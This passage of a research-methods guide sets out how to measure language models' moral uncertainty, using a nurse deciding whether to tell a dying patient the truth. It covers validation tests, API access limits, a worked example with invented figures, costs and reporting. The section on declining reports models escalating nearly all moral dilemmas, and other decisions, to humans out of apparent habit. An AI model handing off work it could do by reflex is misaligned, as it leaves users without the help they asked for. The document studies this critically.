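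If thinking made answers to the trolley dilemma unanimous but split answers to the footbridge dilemma, the two changes could cancel out and the average would show no effect. The results should therefore list the change for each dilemma. Extra runs do make these estimates more precise. With 25 runs per version, the change on a single dilemma is uncertain by about 9 points either way, and with 100 runs by about 4.

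## Checking a measure when no verdict is known to be right

The experiment just described would give every dilemma a number, but it wouldn't show that the number measures moral uncertainty. On questions with known answers, researchers check an uncertainty measure by seeing whether it is higher when the model is wrong. AUROC, the prediction rejection ratio and calibration error are all versions of this check, and they all need someone to mark the verdicts as right or wrong, which nobody can do in the nurse's case.

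Evidence that a measure works on science questions does not show that it works on moral dilemmas. A high score also means something different. A model whose answers split 65/35 on a mathematics problem is probably making mistakes, but the same split on a contested dilemma may fairly reflect the case. Two measures with the same name can also differ. Carro and colleagues applied marginal action entropy, a measure from 2023, to four newer models and found that o3 varied most. They describe it as entropy over repeated replies to one prompt, while the original averages over six question forms, so their result does not show how wording affects the answers.

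The same problem arises outside ethics. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that existing uncertainty measures do well because researchers test them on questions with one clear answer, and that they get worse on ambiguous data. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that when a question had several valid answers, uncertainty scores for correct responses rose towards those for wrong ones. It also reports that models often settled on one reading of an underspecified question and answered it consistently, so the scores stayed low.

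In the nurse's case, a hundred traces might reach different conclusions because both courses are defensible, or the same one because they all rest on the assumption that the patient wants a true answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring how much a model's interpretations of a question vary, rather than how much its answers vary. This improved the detection of ambiguous questions, but the average AUROC was only 0.63.

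Without verdicts known to be right, researchers have to test a measure against something else they can observe. Any one of the tests below can pass a bad measure or fail a good one.

### Agreed and contested dilemmas

The simplest test compares dilemmas that people agree on with dilemmas that they don't. A researcher computes the measure for every dilemma and uses AUROC to check whether it is higher for the contested ones. The scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023 include both kinds, and researchers still use them, for example in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026).

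Both sets start from ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill". For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 drafted 1,142 scenarios, each pairing a good action with one that breaks a rule. Three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and a majority vote decided which scenarios stayed. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had an older OpenAI model expand them to 2,000, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases. Annotators then labelled the rules that each action broke. These scenarios are therefore called "contested" because they were designed to make both actions unattractive, not because a count showed that people disagreed about them.

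Three votes also provide only a rough filter. If only 60% of people thought one action was clearly preferable, at least two of three annotators would still say so 65% of the time. Different models also drafted the two sets, so a measure might separate them by style or by the number of broken rules.

The harder problem is that this check tests the measure and the model together. GPT-4 had clear preferences on most of the ambiguous scenarios, so a measure that gives it low uncertainty scores there may be working correctly. Conversely, OpenAI's smallest models had high marginal entropy on scenarios with obvious answers. They were confident on each question form but inconsistent across forms, so the entropy came from the wording.

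Running two measures on the same model helps separate these explanations. If the verdict counts differ between the contested and easy cases but the answer probability given the trace does not, the probability is the faulty measure. If neither differs, the model may really be as settled on the contested cases as on the easy ones.

Human votes on each dilemma make better labels than the designer's intention. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 items from DailyDilemmas, the set that Yuan and colleagues filtered for their honesty study. Any two of them agreed on the preferable action 65% to 69% of the time, or 0.32 to 0.36 after correcting for chance (Fleiss' κ). Their κ was 0.92 on the clearer question of what would benefit the person described, so carelessness doesn't explain the moral disagreement. If every dilemma were equally divisive, the pairwise agreement on the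 preferable action would correspond to a split of about 79/21. Three votes per dilemma can't show which dilemmas divide people most, because the only possible results are 3–0 and 2–1.

Labelling dilemmas by whether models disagree takes less effort but is circular. Madur defined the disputed set this way and notes that it matches what moral philosophy treats as contested, including the footbridge case, torture in a ticking-bomb case and human embryo editing. This match gives the labels some support, but models can also agree because they were trained similarly. On the ambiguous scenarios of 2023, the choices of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all correlated with one another at 0.75 or more, and at no more than 0.28 with a second cluster of mostly open-source models. A panel drawn only from the first group would have labelled many of those scenarios as settled.

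### Predicting the next verdict

Nobody knows the right verdict on the nurse's case, but anyone can find out what the model says next time. A fresh run therefore provides an answer key of a kind:

1. Run the model once on each dilemma and compute the measure from that trace.
2. Draw a second trace and record whether its verdict differs.
3. Check whether dilemmas with higher scores changed verdict more often.

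Testing whether a measure predicts how often runs disagree reveals little if the measure is built from verdict counts, because the counts already estimate that rate. The test is more informative for measures read from a single trace, such as the hedge-to-verify ratio, stated confidence or the answer probability.

Even a perfect measure would score well below 1 at predicting whether two runs disagree, because disagreement is partly luck. Suppose a model's verdicts split 95/5 on half the dilemmas and 65/35 on the other half. Two runs would disagree 9.5% of the time on the first half and 45.5% on the second, so a measure that told the two halves apart without error would have an AUROC of only 0.73. Researchers should estimate this ceiling from repeated runs before dismissing a measure that scores 0.65.

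Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran a version of the test on rewordings, using models without reasoning. For 200 Reddit disputes, they computed entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against the verdict of run 1. Excluding run 1 from the entropy matters because a stray verdict there would otherwise both raise the entropy and produce flips, making the two correlate by construction.

With that precaution, entropy correlated with the flip rate at 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, without mentioning the held-out run. In the fitted model, the chance of a flip was 15% to 25% when normalised entropy was 0.05, and 35% to 55% when it was 0.4. So spread across runs predicts fragility but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

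Part of the gap exists because some rewordings do more than add noise. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as a plain rerun. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. In more than a third of the disputes, the verdict held under the small edits but flipped under the retelling. Counting verdicts across fresh traces on one wording can't reveal that weakness.

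A model isn't necessarily wrong to change its verdict when a dispute is reworded. In one dispute, a man asks his girlfriend whether she is sure she wants Earl Grey, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety, and she feels judged. Three of the four models' verdicts were that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four verdicts put him at fault. This could be called instability, but a man who is sure of himself in that situation is arguably a little more at fault.

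Two reviewers checked 100 reworded disputes and judged that every one preserved the core conflict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the viewpoint can alter how responsible someone seems. Changing "the nurse" to "I" could likewise alter how responsible the nurse seems.

This test shows only that a measure describes the model. If a model gives the same verdict in every trace out of habit, it will be perfectly predictable, and a measure that scores it as certain will pass.

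### Raising the stakes

No one knows the right verdict on the nurse's case, but most people would agree on which changes strengthen the argument for telling. A researcher can write a series of versions in which that argument gets steadily stronger and check that the measured probability rises too. The dollar amounts that Yuan and colleagues attached to honesty in DoubleBind could serve the same purpose.

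The figures below are invented. The middle column gives the share of traces, out of many, that recommend telling, and the last column gives the probability of telling after one trace per version.

| Version of the nurse's case | Share of traces | After one trace |
|---|---|---|
| The patient changes the subject whenever her prognosis comes up | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| She wonders aloud whether she will be home by summer | 0.45 | 0.99 |
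| She asks, "Am I dying?" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| She asks, and mentions that she hasn't made a will | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| She asks, and no one has arranged care for her young son | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The shares rise steadily, and their entropy is highest near the middle, where the considerations are closest to balanced. The single-trace readings jump between extremes because each follows one line of argument, so they are a poor guide to how closely balanced the considerations are.

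With too few traces, two versions can come out in the wrong order. If their true shares are 0.50 and 0.60, the measured shares will be reversed about one time in five with 20 traces per version, and about one time in fifteen with 100.

A flat line is harder to interpret. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people and models compared pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts. People usually did too, but some stopped doing so when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A model that recommends telling the patient at every step of the series may be applying a strict rule against deception. Many philosophers reject rules that allow no trade-offs, but holding one is a moral position and does not mean the measurement has failed.

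A smooth curve can also mislead, because if each version adds a sentence, a model that responded only to the length of the description would produce a smoothly rising curve. At least one step in the series should therefore strengthen the case without lengthening the description.

### Matching the split of human answers

People's answers provide a standard from outside the model. If 65 of 100 people would tell the patient, a model matches them when it recommends telling in 65 of 100 traces, not in all 100. In the kidney study, people went against the majority choice in 17.3% of their answers across 14 scenarios, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs.

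Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, made this kind of comparison for 32 open-weight models on the Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas. To measure uncertainty, they began each reply with "Case" and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, which gives the leaning before reasoning. Separately, they had each model judge 10,000 random scenarios and, like Takemoto, computed how far the effects of nine factors on its choices lay from the human ones:

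distance = √ Σ (human effect − model effect)²

They then switched on attention dropout, which randomly removes some of the links through which a model draws on earlier text. Developers normally use dropout only in training, if at all. With 10% of the links removed, the distance to people fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. It fell most for Qwen3-1.7B, from 1.81 to 1.30. In a blind test on 100 questions, three annotators' choices were also closer to that model's answers with dropout than without.

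Kwon and colleagues split the models' entropy with the identity used for traces, but over scenarios instead. Mutual information therefore measures how much the choice depends on the scenario, and conditional entropy measures the average doubt within a scenario. For example, a model that puts 0.99 on Case 1 in half the scenarios and 0.99 on Case 2 in the rest has a total entropy of 1 bit, yet is hardly in doubt about any of them. Dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but left conditional entropy almost unchanged, so the models were on average about as sure of each choice with dropout as without it. This supports a different reading from Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to people.

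Some of the rise may be noise. If each scenario got only one random set of removed links, differences between those sets would count as differences between scenarios. Noise can also reduce the measured distance between a model's judgments and people's, even if the model weighs the factors no better. When a model overweights age, for instance, random errors pull its estimated effect of age towards zero, which may bring it closer to the human value. Kwon and colleagues report that dropout worsened agreement on some factors, including age and species, and warn that the extra variability could be undesirable when the stakes are high.

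Their comparison without dropout is more useful for checking a measure. People strongly favoured saving the larger group but were divided over whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions. Confidence varied more between models than between factors, so a confidence figure mostly reflects which of these models produced it.

#### Should a model copy people's disagreement?

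The kidney study argues for comparing a model's answers with the split in human answers. A single model may advise thousands of people, and if it always gives the majority's answer, the minority's view disappears from the advice. One objection is that a single model is not a population, but the researchers reply that the distribution of a deployed model's answers is still what its users receive. The human split is also independent of the model, so a model can't pass the check merely by being consistent with itself.

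One argument against checking a model's moral uncertainty against human survey results is that the same split can come from disagreement or from doubt. If 65 of 100 nurses are certain that they should tell the patient and 35 are certain that they shouldn't, the survey result is 65/35. A survey of 100 nurses who were all torn might give the same result. A model that reproduced the split would be imitating a mixture of confident people in the first case and a hesitant person in the second.

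The target also depends on whom the researcher asks. The kidney researchers note that their human data come mainly from Western, educated and wealthy populations. For the nurse's case, palliative-care staff and patients' families would probably split differently, so the choice of group could change which model looks well matched. A patient might object to advice that depends on a weighted coin, even if the weights accurately reflect public opinion.

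These objections are strong reasons not to treat the human share as the correct probability, but much weaker reasons not to use it to rank dilemmas by how divided people are. If people split 55/45 on one case and 95/5 on another, a useful measure should usually show the model as more divided on the first. A rank correlation across dilemmas tests this without requiring the model's probabilities to match the human shares.

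#### What SimBench shows

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of human answers. They drew on 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine and ChaosNLI, where Chen and colleagues measured the divergence of models from human labels. The score compares the model's distribution Q with the human distribution P and with a uniform guess U:

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

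TVD is the total variation distance, which for two options is just the difference in one option's share. Suppose people split 65/35 on the nurse's case. A model at 70/30 scores 67, a coin toss scores 0, and a model at 99/1 scores −127. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models did worse than a uniform guess. More reasoning made little difference. Claude's score fell to 39.5 with a 4,000-token thinking budget, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 at low effort to 29.0 at high effort. Scores were lower on moral dilemmas and risky choices than on ordinary opinion surveys.

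Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, helped on questions where people agree and hurt where they were most divided. Across 13 pairs of models with and without this training, the benefit fell almost linearly as the entropy of human answers rose, and vanished at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. With two options, that is a split of roughly 76/24, so a dilemma that divides people 65/35 is in the range where tuning hurts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) also found that, on real-world moral dilemmas, models matched people where there was consensus but missed the variety of judgments where there wasn't.

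These scores don't measure the models' own uncertainty. Hu and colleagues asked the tuned models to state a distribution in words, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%", because this predicted people's answers better than the models' token probabilities did. A model can predict that a third of people would withhold the news and still recommend sharing it in every trace. SimBench shows that predicting human disagreement is hard for models, but a good score would not validate a measure based on a model's verdicts.

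### Letting the model decline

A model that can decline to decide should do so more often when it is more uncertain. A researcher can test a measure of uncertainty by computing it with a forced choice, then adding an option to decline and checking whether the model declines most often on the dilemmas with the highest scores.

The published rates of declining differ so much that they need explaining first:

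| Study | How the model could decline | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | A third option beside the two patients, such as flipping a coin | Almost never |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, structured prompts | One of five labels for the verdict | 0.2% to 2.0% |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, open-ended prompt | Giving advice without assigning blame | 21.0% |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | A separate question after the model had made a prediction | 68% to 100% |

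In the kidney study, people regularly chose the coin flip, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, but it still chose the coin flip much less often than people. The study also tried replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves" it, "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", but none of these made indecision common.

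DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, used Moral Machine scenarios that included a description of the driver. Each model first predicted which group the car should save and gave a one-sentence reason. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate the decision to a human. All six models escalated most of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also tested in the kidney study, escalated 97.7% of these dilemmas with a statistical hint about people's choices and 99.9% without one, yet the kidney study doesn't single it out as indecisive.

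The question format can produce both results. When a coin flip is listed as an alternative to the two patients, choosing it allocates a kidney by chance, which a model might reject on moral grounds no matter how uncertain it is. A question about escalating comes after the model has answered, so the model gives up nothing by saying yes, and handing a life-and-death decision to a human sounds responsible. Half the answers to that question also let the model avoid the decision, compared with a third in the kidney study.

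The two studies use different dilemmas and mostly different models, so format may not be the whole explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rates are a cleaner comparison because the same models judged the same disputes. Those models declined at least ten times as often when they no longer had to give a label.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret the high escalation rates as appropriate uncertainty about ethical dilemmas. For some models, a habit of escalating explains the rates just as well. In four other domains, such as loan approval and hotel bookings, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B escalated more than half the time even when their predictions were very accurate. Qwen3.5-9B is better evidence of uncertainty because it normally acted on its predictions once they were about 56% accurate, yet it escalated about 70% of the moral dilemmas. The task also had an answer key, since the model was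 predicting a recorded human choice, and doubt about what a particular driver would want is different from doubt about what is right.

Decline rates near 0% or 100% are useless for checking a measure, because the model does the same thing on nearly every dilemma. Fine-tuning can raise the rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the model declines on the right dilemmas. The kidney researchers trained four models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who sometimes chose to flip a coin. The models then chose the coin often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had not, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

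People's coin flips may be hard to predict. If a person and a model each chose the coin flip at random a quarter of the time, the model would miss 75% of the person's flips. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 65.8% of the three-way choices, about the same as a small neural network and a decision tree built for the task. The human coin flips were also spread fairly evenly over the scenarios, so they are weak evidence of which dilemmas are hard.

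Someone has to decide which open-ended replies count as declining to give a verdict, and Huang's two judge models disagreed about this. A human reader agreed with one judge on 88% of replies and with the other on 78%, and again almost none of the disagreements were about which side a reply took. Verdict counts are therefore more reliable than abstention rates, and a test that relies on abstentions should report how often the judges agreed.

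Putting a price on declining could move the rates away from the extremes. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's framework, escalating costs c_l in human labour and acting wrongly costs c_w. If the model's chance of being right is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_w, so the model should escalate when

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should escalate when p, its probability of being right, is below 75%. If an error is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90%. A researcher could present the same dilemma at many ratios and find where the model starts to escalate. A switch at a ratio of 3 would imply that p is about 67%. In the nurse's case, "right" could mean the verdict that the ward's senior doctor would endorse, so p would be the model's probability that the doctor would agree.

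Reasoning models may be suited to this test. In the four other domains, telling Qwen3.5-9B that errors cost four times as much barely improved its decisions without thinking. With thinking, its share of cost-optimal decisions rose from 62% to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with more reasoning and the same cost information. Models differ widely in when they prefer to escalate, even within one family, so the implied probabilities can be used to rank dilemmas for one model but not to compare models. The test will also fail on some dilemmas. In the nurse's case, calling the palliative-care doctor before answering may be best even if the nurse has no doubts about telling.

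## A full measurement, from access to report

To measure a model's moral uncertainty about the nurse's case, a researcher must first find out what the model's owner lets users see. In late 2026, the leading commercial models show too little for most of the methods described so far, so the researcher may have to choose between a model that many people consult and one that allows a complete measurement.

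### What the providers expose

The table covers the main commercial models and two families with downloadable weights, using the providers' documentation.

| Model | Reasoning the user can read | Answer probabilities | Choice of temperature | Thinking off | Continue from a supplied trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Summary, on request | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Summary, on request | No | No | No | No |
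| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Summary, on request | No | No | Up to high effort | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Summary, on request | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 4 models | Summary, on request | No | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss, Qwen3 (open weights) | Full trace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove temperature and token probabilities from their requests. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary of Claude's reasoning and that no setting returns the raw trace. The entry on Claude's answer probabilities is based on *Beyond Sycophancy*, which received none from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there is no sign that Anthropic has added them since. Google Cloud lists "low" as the lowest thinking level for Gemini 4.

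Access to answer probabilities has narrowed over the past two years. Dong (2025) announced them for Google's models in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. When J_Kvt asked on Google's forum why newer models returned none, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that this was intended for all 3.x models. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, but since 1 December 2026 Google has sent requests for it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* still got some probabilities from GPT-5.1. If a study read answer probabilities from those older models, researchers therefore can't repeat it on current flagships.

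Some settings fail without warning. According to Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a requested temperature instead of rejecting it, so a paper could report a temperature that never applied. On recent Claude models, a setting called top_p is fixed by default at 0.99, so at each step the program samples only from the most probable tokens that together reach 99%. If the model gives "tell" a probability of 99.5% after a trace, no sampled answer will be "withhold".

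An instruction or setting that seems to turn thinking off may not do so. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" doesn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* doesn't guarantee that the "minimal" level turns thinking off, so Madur's "off" condition for Gemini 3 Flash may have included some thinking.

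### What each level of access permits

| What the user has | Measures within reach |
|---|---|
| Replies, summaries and token counts | Verdict counts, refusal rate, spread between wordings and between models, stated confidence, trace length |
| The same, plus a thinking switch | Also the leaning before reasoning, by counting immediate answers |
| The weights | Also the answer probability given the trace, the split of entropy within and between traces, forced answers, resampled continuations, and signals in the full text |

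Users can get the most important measure, the verdict distribution, from every model. Without answer probabilities, however, they can't tell whether each trace ended with nearly all the probability on one verdict or with it split among several.

Summaries are a poor substitute for the trace. Claude and Gemini return no summary unless the user asks for one, and Google's *Gemini thinking* notes that a summary may still be missing if the model reasoned little. A program that counts hedges would score a missing summary as 0, meaning no doubt. Asking for the reasoning in the reply can also fail, because several recent Claude models may refuse requests that try to extract it. A careless count would record such a refusal as a refusal to judge the nurse's case.

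A researcher also cannot keep a commercial model's reasoning while changing the dilemma it was responding to. If someone edits an earlier message to say that the relatives have barely seen the patient in years, GPT-6.2 loses its earlier reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error by default if the old reasoning is sent back with the edited message. Each altered version of the dilemma therefore needs fresh runs.

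Google also sells Gemini Decision 1, a model that returns what Releasebot's copy calls calibrated decisions without writing any output. It might give a probability for the nurse's case in one call, but nobody could check the calibration without a known answer, and the probability would describe Gemini Decision 1, not the model giving advice.

### The nurse's case, start to finish

Suppose a researcher has an open-weight model whose thinking can be switched on or off, and wants to know how divided the model is on whether the nurse should tell the patient. All the figures in this example are invented.

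1. Write four prompts, made of two phrasings with the options in both orders. Every prompt asks what the nurse should do.
2. Measure the leaning before reasoning. Close the thinking at once, add "The better option is", and read the probabilities of the two letters. The probability of telling averages 0.80 over the four prompts.
3. Draw 12 traces per prompt at temperature 1, with no cut-off on unlikely tokens, and let each run to its own end. Of the 48 runs, 8 end in a refusal. The other 40 traces give 26 verdicts for telling and 14 for withholding.
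4. Read the probability of each verdict at the end of its trace. It is 0.98 in all 40.
5. Cut five traces at three checkpoints to see when the verdict forms.

The share for telling is 26/40, or 0.65, and its 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.78. To split the entropy, the researcher averages the final probabilities over the traces:

- Overall probability of telling: 0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.02 = 0.644
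- Total entropy, from a 0.644/0.356 split: 0.94 bits
- Average entropy within a trace, from a 0.98/0.02 split: 0.14 bits
- Entropy between traces: 0.94 − 0.14 = 0.80 bits

About 85% of the model's uncertainty comes from differences between traces. A patient's daughter who asked for advice would get a confident answer, but another relative who asked the same question would have a nearly even chance of getting the opposite answer.

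Forty verdicts are enough to show that the model is divided, but they give only a rough estimate of the split. The true share for telling could be anywhere from half to more than three quarters. The entropy looks better known, at roughly 0.78 to 1 bit, because entropy changes little near an even split. Correcting for the sample size would add only about 0.02 bits.

The four prompts gave 7, 6, 7 and 6 verdicts for telling out of ten each, so there is no sign that the wording drives the split. But ten verdicts per prompt are enough to detect only a very large effect. Even if two prompts had the same true share, their counts would differ by two or more about half the time. Any effect of wording would also be included in the 0.80 bits, which is a reason to report the four counts.

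Reasoning seems to have moved the model towards withholding, and the chance that two runs disagree rose from 32% to 47%. The evidence is modest because the leaning before reasoning, 0.80, lies only just outside the interval for the share after it, and the baseline came from an empty thinking block, which is unusual for a reasoning model.

### When the verdict forms

For the checkpoints, the researcher chose five run numbers before drawing any traces, so the choice couldn't depend on how the traces ended. Each trace is cut after 150, 300 and 450 tokens. From each cut, the model finishes the reasoning 20 times. The table shows the share of those continuations that recommend telling, and the forced answer at 300 tokens for comparison. (For simplicity, none of the five traces or their continuations ends in a refusal.)

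| Trace | Final verdict | Resampled, 150 tokens | Resampled, 300 tokens | Resampled, 450 tokens | Forced, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Tell | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Tell | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Withhold | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Withhold | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

After 150 tokens, the shares for all five traces are still close to the overall share of 0.65, so the opening has had little effect on the outcome. Trace 5 is still evenly balanced at 300 tokens but leans heavily towards withholding by 450.

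The table can be summarised by the average chance that two continuations from the same cut disagree, which is 0.47 between fresh traces, 0.47 after 150 tokens, 0.35 after 300, 0.12 after 450 and 0.04 at the end of the trace. More than half of the fall happens between 300 and 450 tokens, which suggests that the verdict depends on how the model weighs the considerations late in the trace rather than on which one it mentions first. The next step would be to read the text between those two cuts. With only five traces, the timing is rough, and a second set of five could shift it noticeably.

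Trace 2 shows why the forced answer needs its own column. Forcing an answer at 300 tokens gives telling a probability of 0.40, but 18 of 20 continuations from that point end in telling.

### Three ways to get it wrong

An evaluator who had less time, or who trusted a run's final number more readily, could report a quite different result for the same model.

| Protocol | What it would report |
|---|---|
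| One trace | 98% certain, 0.14 bits |
| Three traces | Unanimous, 0 bits (32% of the time), or split two to one, 0.92 bits |
| Refusals removed | 65% tell, 35% withhold, nothing about refusals |

With only one trace, the researcher would conclude that the model is settled, and about one time in three would report that it favors withholding. The researcher would miss 0.80 of the 0.94 bits of uncertainty.

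Three traces can produce only two entropy scores. The model looks certain if all three agree and close to a coin toss if they split, so neither score reveals a lean of about 65/35. The majority verdict would be withholding 28% of the time, so two researchers who each drew three traces could easily publish opposite findings about what the model recommends.

Removing refusals leaves the 65/35 split unchanged but hides that one run in six ends without advice. It may also hide a tendency toward one answer among the refused runs. Since the weights are available, the researcher can force an answer at the end of each refused trace. If 7 of the 8 forced answers favour withholding, the share for telling over all 48 traces would be 27/48, or 56%, noticeably closer to an even split. The model didn't give these answers as advice to anyone, so they should be reported alongside the main count but not added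 to it.

### What it costs

The cost estimates use 656 tokens per trace, the median in Huang's data.

| Part | Tokens for one dilemma | Tokens for 50 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers before reasoning | Under 100 | Under 5,000 |
| 48 full traces | 31,000 | 1,570,000 |
| Final answer probabilities | No extra | No extra |
| Forced answers at 15 cuts | Under 100 | Under 5,000 |
| 20 continuations at 15 cuts | 107,000 | 5,340,000 |

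The continuations are the first thing to drop when money is short. They take 77% of the tokens and show when the verdict forms, which is a secondary question for most studies. The cheaper method described earlier, which finishes each of the 48 traces once from each cut, would take about 51,000 tokens.

If that is still too expensive, the next step is to halve the number of traces. The remaining traces would still show a split, but not which side is ahead. In a study of many dilemmas, this is usually better than dropping dilemmas. The four prompts and the forced answers before reasoning should stay, since they add almost nothing to the cost.

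On a commercial model, only the trace runs are possible, and the provider charges for reasoning the user never sees. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so 48 traces of 656 tokens would cost about $1.26. Releasebot lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $20 per million, which would make the cost $0.63. If the traces averaged 20,000 tokens, within the range OpenAI gives for its own models, the 48 runs would cost about $38 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $19 on Gemini 4 Carbon.

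A low cap on output tokens is a poor way to save money. Google explains that its cap cuts the model off partway without making it plan a shorter trace, and that users still pay for the thinking. The longest traces then return no verdict. If the model takes longest when it works through the family's side in detail, a cap would disproportionately remove verdicts for withholding. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. Lowering the thinking level is a legitimate way to save money, but it changes what the study measures.

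### What a report must state

Another researcher should be able to repeat the measurement, or work out why a repeat came out differently. That requires the following details, with values from the nurse's case where they help:

- Model version and date. Give the exact version and the first and last days of sampling. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a count that ran across that date would mix two models under one name.
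- Thinking budget. Give the setting, the median and range of reasoning tokens the model actually used, and the number of runs with none.
- Sampling settings. Give the temperature and any cut-off on unlikely tokens, including the provider's defaults, and say so if the provider doesn't disclose them.
- Prompt wordings. Print every version in full, with the order of the options and the position of the instructions. GPT-6.2 places top-level instructions after the user's input, and moving instructions can change verdicts, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.
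- N. Separate runs sent from verdicts received, in total and for each wording, and give an interval. Here that is 48 runs and 40 verdicts, with 65% for telling (50% to 78%).
- Refusals. Count refusals, non-committal replies and unfinished runs separately, and explain who or what classified them.
- Cutting rule. Say where the cuts fell, how the traces were chosen, and how many continuations followed each cut and at what settings. Here the cuts fell after 150, 300 and 450 tokens, in five runs chosen in advance, with 20 continuations each at temperature 1.
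- Answer suffix. Quote the exact text after the cut, including the markers that close the thinking. The gpt-oss format, which Ronacher sets out, needs one marker to end the reasoning message and several more to open a new message labelled as the final answer. Omitting any of them puts the model in a context its training didn't cover.
- Units. Say whether entropy is in bits, and whether the figure includes a correction for sample size.
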